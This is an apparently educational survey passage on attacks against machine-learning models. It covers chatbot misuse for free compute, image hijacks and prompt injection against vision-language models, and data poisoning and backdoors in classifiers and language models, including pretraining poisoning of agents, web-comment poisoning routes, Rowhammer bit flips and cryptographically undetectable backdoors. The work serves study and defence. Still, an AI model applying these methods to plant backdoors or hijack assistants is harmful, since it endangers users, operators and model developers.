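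On WikiMIA, a test made from Wikipedia, ReproMIA reached an average AUC of 94% for texts of 128 tokens, compared with 86% for the best earlier method. AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 50%. On MIMIR, a harder test, ReproMIA's AUC was 49% to 58% on everything except computer code. On code, it did about as well as measuring the model's loss.

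The MIMIR result, which is close to chance, is a better guide than the WikiMIA result to whether a particular document was in a training set. WikiMIA separates training texts from outside texts by date, so the outside texts are newer, while MIMIR takes both from the same sources. Vectors trained on WikiMIA may therefore have learned to recognise newer writing. The WikiMIA test also seems small, since ReproMIA's detection rates on individual models are all multiples of 1/61.

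Huang and colleagues did better with image generators. On Stable Diffusion, adding a learned pattern to the image raised AUC to about 76%, from about 72% for the strongest earlier method. In either case, the tester needs examples already known to be in or out of the training data, and access to probabilities or losses, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Free work from restricted assistants

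A photo classifier that counts squares is doing a task its owner never offered, which is a sign of an attack. A general chatbot is meant to take on new tasks, so giving it one is an attack only if the person doing so has no right to.

Companies often restrict a general model to a narrow job, such as customer service, but some customers use it for other tasks. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a developer who turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support bot into a coding assistant and published instructions for doing the same elsewhere. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the description of a project that went further by adapting OpenCode, a free coding tool, to use Chipotle's bot as its default model. The project's makers were also looking at the bots of Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA.

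CX Foundation (2026) reports that users were also getting Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to perform tasks outside its purpose, and reproduces a March 2026 post that advertised Rufus as a way to use Claude for free. According to CX Foundation, Chipotle had by then tightened the restrictions on its bot but Amazon had not. In the description that Downes quotes in June, Chipotle's bot still works, so either the fix was incomplete or the project's makers were exaggerating. *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, in The Information, reports that the supplier of the clothing company Gap's chatbot apologised after someone got it to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany. That user wanted forbidden answers and may not have cared about free computation.

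These cases come close to the theft of computing power that Elsayed and colleagues predicted in 2018, but they didn't involve adversarial reprogramming. Nobody searched for an adversarial program or needed a label map, because the bots could already write code and the users got around an instruction not to. The thief therefore puts almost no effort into searching, while the company pays for each answer. A single answer costs little, so the losses depend on volume, and a coding tool that sends requests automatically is more worrying than a customer who asks one question.

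### Images that impose a task

Optimised inputs still matter for vision-language models, which take images and text together. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, looked for single images that control such a model whatever the user types. If M(x, c) is the model's output for image x and user text c, and B(c) is the behaviour the attacker wants, they searched for

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\sum_{c\in C}L\big(M(x,c),B(c)\big)$$

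This search has the same form as the search for a frame, with the user's text in place of the small picture. The researchers ran it with white-box access to LLaVA, using tens of thousands of ordinary instructions as C, and tested most of the resulting images on instructions not used in the search.

In one attack, the image made the model output a fixed sentence that sent the user to a malicious website. The attack worked 94% of the time when no pixel value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and never when the limit was 2. In another, the image made the model write a command that emailed the user's text to the attacker. That attack worked 73% of the time with a limit of 8 and 96% with a limit of 32.

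The fixed sentence resembles the toaster sticker, because the output is the same whatever the user writes. The email command is much closer to reprogramming, because the model has to copy each user's text into the right place.

Bailey and colleagues also made images that have the same effect as a written prompt. They instructed LLaVA to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each next word over thousands of unrelated requests, and searched for an image that produced the same probabilities without the instruction. They needed the full probabilities because the answer to most requests, such as one about the capital of the United States, does not depend on where the tower is. With no limit on the changes to the image, the model answered 17 of 20 test questions as if the tower were in Rome, and inferred that the nearby river was the Tiber. With a limit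 of 8, it answered only one that way.

None of the fixed-sentence images worked on a model that was not used in the search. An image made for two models at once worked on both, but failed every time on a third.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, report much better transfer. They wanted an altered image to make the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. They altered the image to raise the probability of the desired answer and to push the model's middle layers towards the state that the attacker's question and picture would produce. They had found that the model combines the image with the user's question in these layers.

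Images made on one open model succeeded on other models 66% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the best of four older methods. Success rates varied widely between models, from 81–96% on BLIP-2, an older model, to 13–29% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, even though the attackers had prepared the images on its predecessor. They also chose the best starting model for each victim, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

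These images probably did not give the models a new task. Each set of tests used the same question and picture throughout, such as a photo of a sheep and a question about which animal it shows, so an image that only makes the model say "sheep" would pass. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes a similar attack that assumes white-box access and tries to force the same response to many different questions with one image. By the distinction drawn for the toaster sticker, both attacks are closer to targeted evasion than to reprogramming. The 2023 email command is a more convincing example of an image that imposes a task.

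### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to models' difficulty in reliably separating trusted instructions from untrusted content, and note that the security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The attacker can place an image hijack on a website, but a sentence in plain English can be enough, so the attack may not require gradients or a search.

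Prompt injection and reprogramming both redirect an unaltered model through its input, but they harm different people. Someone who reprograms a model, or gets a restaurant's chatbot to write code for free, controls the whole input and receives the answer, at the operator's expense. An injection attacker controls only part of the input, and the user gets the wrong answer or loses private data. The user may supply the attacker's part without knowing it. *GhostPrompt* (2026) describes an attack in which a user copies a ready-made prompt from a website to get better reviews from a vision-language model. An attacker has tampered with the prompt, so the model ignores the user's task and returns a reply that the attacker chose in advance.

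## Planting a backdoor through the training data

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to change the model, whereas reprogramming and prompt injection leave it as its owner trained it. Often the easiest way to change the model is to tamper with its training examples. Gu and colleagues showed how to do this with image classifiers in 2017, and most later poisoning attacks are variations on their method.

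### Stamp, relabel, mix and train

The attacker picks a trigger, say a small yellow square, and a target label, say "toaster". They copy some of the training photos and stamp the trigger on each copy. If x is a photo, t is an image containing the trigger, and m is a mask, the stamped photo is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

The mask is 1 where the square goes and 0 everywhere else, so x′ takes the square from t and the rest from x. The attacker then labels every stamped copy "toaster", whatever it shows, and mixes the copies into the clean training set. Finally, someone trains the network as usual, which now reduces this total loss:

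$$\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_j L(\theta, x'_j, y_t)$$

The first sum covers the clean photos with their correct labels, and the second covers the stamped photos with the target label $y_t$.

At first, a stamped photo of a banana labelled "toaster" has a high loss, so it strongly affects the weight updates. All the stamped photos share the square, and almost no clean photo has it, so a few weights that detect the square and raise the score for "toaster" can reduce the loss of every stamped photo in the second sum and barely affect the first. The network doesn't have to memorise each stamped photo separately. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one doing the original task and the other detecting the trigger, except that training has to fit both into a single network.

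Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested how much a trigger's effect depends on the image it is stamped on. They poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 stamped images, 0.5% of the training set, all showing the same kind of sign. On new signs of that kind, the trigger produced the target label 99.6% of the time. It also worked on 54.6% of signs overall, although no other kind had carried it in training. The trigger worked even without a sign, producing the target label on at least 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class.

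Stamping the trigger on more kinds of sign helped the attacker more than stamping it on more images. With 2,000 stamped images of one kind of sign, the trigger worked on 67.1% of all signs. When the 2,000 images were spread over ten kinds, it worked on 95.8%. An attacker who wants a narrower backdoor can add "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues used these to make a trigger that worked on 97% of signs from one class and only 12.1% of the others.

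Networks also learn shortcuts without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls these flaws "natural trojans" and gives the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. Poisoning works because training cannot distinguish a planted regularity from a real one.

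### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the attack success rate as

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \ne y_t\big]$$

where T(x) is the input x with the trigger added. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class.

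Suppose the photo-labelling company tests a downloaded model on 10,000 photos, of which 1,000 show toasters. The model labels 9,150 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 91.5%. An honestly trained version would have labelled 9,200 correctly, but the company has no such version for comparison. The attacker stamps the yellow square on the 9,000 photos without toasters, and the model labels 8,730 of them "toaster", so the attack success rate is 97%. If the attacker had included the toaster photos, even a model with no backdoor could have scored about 10% by recognising the toasters.

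The company's test misses the backdoor because none of its photos has the yellow square in the corner. It measures how well training reduced the first sum, but not the second.

Poisoned data could still be noticed if it made the model worse at its ordinary work. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, show why this effect can be tiny. Suppose a share ε of the training data is poisoned, and this moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is at its minimum at the best weights for clean data, so a small move away from them raises it only in proportion to ε². If ε is 0.1%, ε² is one in a million. This is an idealisation. When the researchers corrupted language models' training data, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, which they attribute to rare, highly informative examples. They also used higher poisoning rates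 than backdoor studies do, and did not plant a backdoor.

### Digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST digits. Their triggers were a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one attack, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of digits with the trigger, while the error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. They also tested all 90 attacks that turn one particular digit into another. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the digits it was added to, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

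The attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set. Adding more stamped images made the trigger more reliable and the network slightly worse on clean digits. In some cases, Gu and colleagues also had to change training settings such as the step size. The digit results therefore apply to an attacker who controls the training, and not necessarily to one who can only add examples to the data.

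They then used stickers about the size of a Post-it note to poison a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs, aiming to make it label stop signs as speed-limit signs. The table gives the results in percent.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
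| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The backdoored networks' overall accuracy looked normal, but they were 4 to 12 percentage points worse on clean speed-limit signs. A buyer who knew how a network without a backdoor scores on each type of sign might have become suspicious. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

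In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer had become trigger detectors. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But in one of these networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present.

Those neurons helped the backdoor survive transfer learning. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the later ones from scratch on clean images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a network without the backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

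This backdoor is much weaker than the original, since the sticker now causes some extra mistakes but no longer produces a label the attacker chose. The paper's headline drop of 25 points comes from a version where the attackers also multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20. The user in this experiment also left the layers containing those neurons unchanged, which is common practice but the best case for the attacker.

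### Faint triggers and correct labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker with far less control. This attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data, and can add only a few images, as a single insider on a data-collection team might. The attacks targeted face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 photos. The attacker's goal was to be recognised as someone else, such as an employee with access to a building.

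About 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough when the key was a single photo and the attacker only needed very similar images to trigger the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore require far less poisoned data than the 10% used in the digit experiment.

Chen and colleagues also made their triggers hard to notice. One method blends the trigger into the whole photo by setting every entry of m in the stamping formula to a small fraction such as 0.1, which leaves a faint pattern over the face. Another uses an ordinary object as the trigger, such as a particular pair of reading glasses. Different people who wear that pair are then recognised as the target person, while another pair has no effect. An attacker can also train with a faint pattern and show the camera a stronger one later.

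These poisoned images are easier to find because their labels are wrong, even when the trigger is faint. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole training set by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and anyone looking at them could see that their labels were wrong.

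Clean-label poisoning uses only images whose labels look right. Simply stamping the yellow square on real photos of toasters does not work well. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped 25% of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the classes they tried. The network can already recognise a toaster by its shape, so learning the square does little to lower the loss.

The solution was to make the stamped photos hard for the network to recognise while keeping them convincing to a person. One method uses a generative network, which produces images from short lists of numbers. The attacker finds the list for a toaster and the list for something else, mixes the two, and generates an image that still looks like a toaster but has weaker toaster features. The other method is an untargeted evasion attack on the training photo, computed on a separate network because the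 attacker has no access to the one the victim will train. With either method, the attacker then adds the trigger square and keeps the correct label. The network now has trouble recognising the toaster itself, so the square is the easiest clue to the label. Both methods produced working backdoors.

Turner and colleagues also made the trigger fainter and repeated it in all four corners so that it would survive the cropping and flipping that developers often apply during training. The 2020 survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* describes a clean-label attack that keeps the trigger secret until the attacker uses it.

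### Poisoning a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, so an attacker has no separate label to change. A poisoned document contains the trigger followed by the text the attacker wants the model to write after it. The model learns from such text mostly in pretraining, when developers train it on a huge collection of documents, largely from the web. They then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers, and often through preference training, which uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

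Attackers can poison all of these. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) review earlier attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, including one from 2023 in which Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make the language model T5 treat phrases of their choice as negative. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that earlier attacks commonly used tens of poisoned examples.

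An attacker who supplies preference judgements can favour harmful answers whenever the request contains the trigger. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to get high scores, so the trigger reaches the assistant indirectly. Rando and Tramèr attacked a reward model's data in this way in 2023, and others later found that methods without a separate reward model are vulnerable too.

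Researchers usually measured the poisoned data needed to backdoor a model during pretraining as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the data. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, so an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to reach 0.1%. If attackers always had to poison 0.1%, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more data and attackers would need to write far more.

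### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

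The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the hidden behaviour was writing gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for text that is hard to predict. If adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

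The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data, the earlier figure, would have required about 155,000 such documents.

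The backdoor's strength varied between models. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the larger models' by roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents.

A likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they teach the model almost nothing that contradicts the poisoned examples. Adding more of them lowers the percentage of poison without cancelling its effect. Larger models also learn more from each example. But further training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor in another experiment, in which Souly and colleagues had taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words.

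That experiment also varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the number of poisoned examples the model had seen again mostly determined the success rate. The same was true when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the model still refused harmful questions without the trigger. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

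The agreement across these experiments strongly suggests that the number of poisoned examples is a more useful measure than their percentage of the training data. It doesn't show that 250 would be enough in every case. Anthropic notes that gibberish is an easier behaviour to plant than writing insecure code, and the team's pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer.

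### A harmful behaviour needs more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn three models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. The team ran each agent 32 times on every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once.

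With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion weights) issued the command on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they scored as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the trigger. The successful documents described the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about some computer system. Documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations reached only 3.2% with the same file-path trigger. The prose documents are also harder to spot when filtering training data.

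Here 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents containing the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. The gibberish study got a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents and a similar amount of text in total. The comparison is imperfect because the later training could have removed much of the effect, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

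Hu and colleagues did not test whether the required number stays constant as the training data grows, since they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens. They found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest agent and 51.9% for the middle one. The trend is worrying because frontier models are far larger, but nobody has published such an experiment at that scale.

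### Getting poison into web-scale data

Buying expired domains that a dataset links to can be a cheap way to poison it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. That is around 40,000 images, 800 times as many as Chen and colleagues needed for their face recognition backdoor, though they attacked a very different kind of model.

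An attacker might also plant a backdoor through Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training data. The 0.27% figure looks too high, since it would require Wikipedia to make up about 4% of Dolma. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a newer version of Dolma.

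Graf and colleagues examined a more open route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for the new version of Dolma. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

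$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues point out that automated commenting can handle this volume. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, so an attacker who looked for comment sections first would save most of the effort. However, websites may block spam in ways that saved copies do not show, and AI companies may filter their data more strictly.

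This estimate also doesn't show that comments can easily plant a backdoor, even when combined with the 250-document result. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false or slanted claims they had planted.

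Such claims can influence a model without any trigger. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the share of test questions on which the model preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction tuning, the share was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model, and larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their triggers. The difference may arise because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely affects its response to a trigger that is absent from the tuning data.

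## Planting a backdoor without the training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a trained model without seeing its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, imagine someone who downloads a self-driving network, alters it so that a special roadside sign makes the car do a U-turn, and republishes it. Developers often publish a model's weights but keep the training data private, so this attacker has no clean examples to mix with those stamped with the trigger.

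Liu and colleagues first tried to plant the backdoor without clean examples. They took a face recognition network and trained it further on photos of people who were not in its original training data, each stamped with the trigger. The trigger then worked on 99% of photos of these people, but on only 36% of photos of people from the original data. The extra training had changed the weights too little to override what the network had learned from the original data.

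### A trigger built around a neuron

The method that worked starts from the network's own neurons. The attacker picks a shape for the trigger, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and a neuron in one of the middle layers. Some neurons barely respond to anything inside the shape, so Liu and colleagues chose the neuron t with the largest total connection to the layer before it:

$$\sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

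Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron j in the earlier layer. The attacker then adjusts the pixels inside the shape by gradient descent until the chosen neuron is as active as possible. In the face network, this raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107, while a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0.

The "toaster" sticker came from a similar search that targeted the output label instead of an internal neuron. When Liu and colleagues targeted the output label and then retrained the network, the trigger worked on only 18.7% of stamped photos from the original dataset, compared with 100% when they targeted an internal neuron.

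Next, the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. For each person the network can recognize, Liu and colleagues started with an average of many public face photos and changed its pixels until the network classified it as that person with high confidence. The resulting images rarely look like the person, but they can replace real photos during retraining.

Finally, the attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. The retraining data includes each substitute image twice, once unaltered with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. Retraining strengthens the path from the neuron to the target label. It also weakens other connections to that label, so that the network does not misclassify ordinary faces as the target.

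The table gives results for four networks. The outside data came from similar datasets that were not used to train or test the original network.

| Original task | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate, original data (%) | Attack success rate, outside data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 2.6 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Recognising spoken numbers | 3.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Estimating age from a photo | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
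| Judging the attitude of a sentence | 3.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

A fifth network steered a simulated car, and its steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when the trigger sign stood beside the road.

Lost accuracy and a visible trigger can make the attack harder to hide. The face network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.4%, and anyone can measure the original network's accuracy for comparison because that network is public. A trigger covering 10% of the photo avoided this loss, but one covering 4% lowered accuracy by 22.8 points. Fainter triggers were also less effective. In one series of tests, the attack success rate on the original data was 98.8% for a solid trigger and 36.2% for one that was 70% transparent.

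The attack needs little computing power. Retraining the face network took under four hours on a laptop. Making the substitute faces took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, according to the paper's timings, although the paper also says that the whole attack takes less than a day.

### Changing a single bit

An attacker can also skip retraining and edit the weights directly. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing one bit of one weight. A full-precision weight takes up 32 bits, which encode a sign, an exponent and a fraction called the mantissa:

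$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times (1+\text{mantissa})$$

The weight 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent makes it 127, which doubles the weight to 1.5. Flipping the first bit of the exponent would instead give about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$ and could wreck the network, so the attacker has to choose the bit carefully.

The attacker chooses a weight that connects a neuron to a label in the final layer, then computes a trigger that makes this neuron very active. In Li and colleagues' example, the neuron outputs 0.1 on an ordinary photo and 10 on a photo with the trigger. Doubling the weight adds 0.075 to the label's score on the ordinary photo and 7.5 on the triggered one. As in the neuron-based attack of 2017, the backdoor combines a trigger that excites a neuron with a stronger link from that neuron to the target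 label.

Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and reduced accuracy on clean images by an average of 0.06%. The attacker needs to know the model's weights, have a few clean images, and run a program on the same machine as the model. The program can then use Rowhammer, which reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. This changes the model in memory but not the model file on disk.

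The one-bit attack is much less precise on real memory chips. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated it on three memory modules and found that hammering also flipped bits the attacker had not chosen. On the worst module, the attack success rate for a small network fell to 66.7%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. In their own method, they first map which bits flip on the particular module, then choose which parts of the model to place there. This method reached a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy above 83%.

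Part of that success comes from evasion. On the same small network, the computed trigger produced the attacker's label 49% or 62% of the time before any bits were flipped, depending on how the network stored its weights. Flipping bits raised these figures to 90% and 95%. The attack therefore combines an adversarial patch with a backdoor, and its success rate overstates the effect of the altered weights.

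A backdoor planted this way also disappears when the owner reloads the model from disk, so someone who inspects a freshly loaded copy will find nothing wrong.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to models that run on a graphics chip sharing memory with the main processor. The attack success rate averaged 88.9%, with 86.3% clean accuracy. The attacker has to pause the victim's program twice at exact moments. Operating systems normally allow this only for programs running under the same user account or with administrator rights, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to do damage.

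Bit flips can also change language models. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed 12 bits of Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, and made it favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi. Its answers shifted by more than a set threshold on about 85% of test prompts, compared with 19.3% after 12 random flips. The chosen flips barely changed its general abilities. The bias needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as defined here.

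### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's behaviour depends on its weights and its architecture, which is the arrangement of operations it applies to the input. An attacker can add a trigger-detecting path to the architecture. Retraining changes weights, so it can leave this path intact.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds a path to the image classifier ResNet-18. The path runs from the input to just before the final classification layer, bypassing the layers in between. It divides each pixel value by 255, multiplies it by 10,000 and drops the decimals, then checks how many results are even.

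To add the trigger, the attacker changes pixel values by at most 1, which nobody can see. For example, a pixel value of 103 gives 4,039, which is odd, so the attacker lowers it to 102, which gives 4,000. If $x_i$ is the whole number for pixel value i, the path computes

$$A = \exp\left(\alpha\left(\sum_i \frac{1+\cos(\pi x_i)}{2} - \beta\right)\right)$$

The fraction is 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, so the sum counts the even numbers. The attacker sets the threshold β to, say, 900 out of 1,000, and α controls how sharply the path responds. A is close to zero below the threshold, so the network behaves normally. Above it, A becomes large and overwhelms the features the rest of the network computed, which spoils the prediction.

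In most photos, about half the numbers should be even, so the path should rarely respond by accident. It could respond to a picture that is almost entirely pure black or pure white, because the values 0 and 255 both give even numbers. Resizing a photo or saving it as a compressed JPEG would probably scramble the trigger.

The path has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot change it. It adds almost nothing on clean photos, so fine-tuning on them doesn't adapt the other weights to it. But unlike a change to the weights, the extra path is visible to anyone who reads the model's code. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker hides the code before republishing the model. A user who copies only the weights into a standard ResNet-18 gets a model without the backdoor.

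### Backdoors based on cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells a service that slightly alters an application, such as by changing the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

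Formally, the company delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a key. For an application x, the key lets it compute a nearby application x′ on which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only send inputs and see outputs can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier h. If A is such a test, and it answers 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then

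$$\big|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here n sets the level of security, much like the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, so for large n the test does almost no better than guessing. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same holds for tests that can also read every weight.

A simple version uses a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group. An added part of the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all n results match, the network outputs whatever the attacker has encoded in the sign of one particular input number. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. An ordinary input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, or about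 one in a million for 20 groups, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing at most one sign per group.

This version stores the secret bits in the network, so anyone who reads the network can use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a digital signature, which uses a secret key to produce signatures and a public key that can only check them.

The attacker generates both keys and builds the signature check into the network. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. A normal application has no valid signature, so the network gives its usual answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part with the secret key and writes the signature into the other part, which might be digits that hardly matter. The check then succeeds, and the attacker's answer replaces the network's.

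Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check and find the public key. But they cannot produce a valid signature, so they cannot find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help them create new ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier.

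Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect the backdoor from fine-tuning. They show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but its loss has zero gradient with respect to every weight. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune the network for a new task would notice that it had learned nothing, so this protection works best against a buyer who expects little change.

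### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

The signature check can be visible in the weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues needed another construction for white-box undetectability. It applies to an older type of model called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

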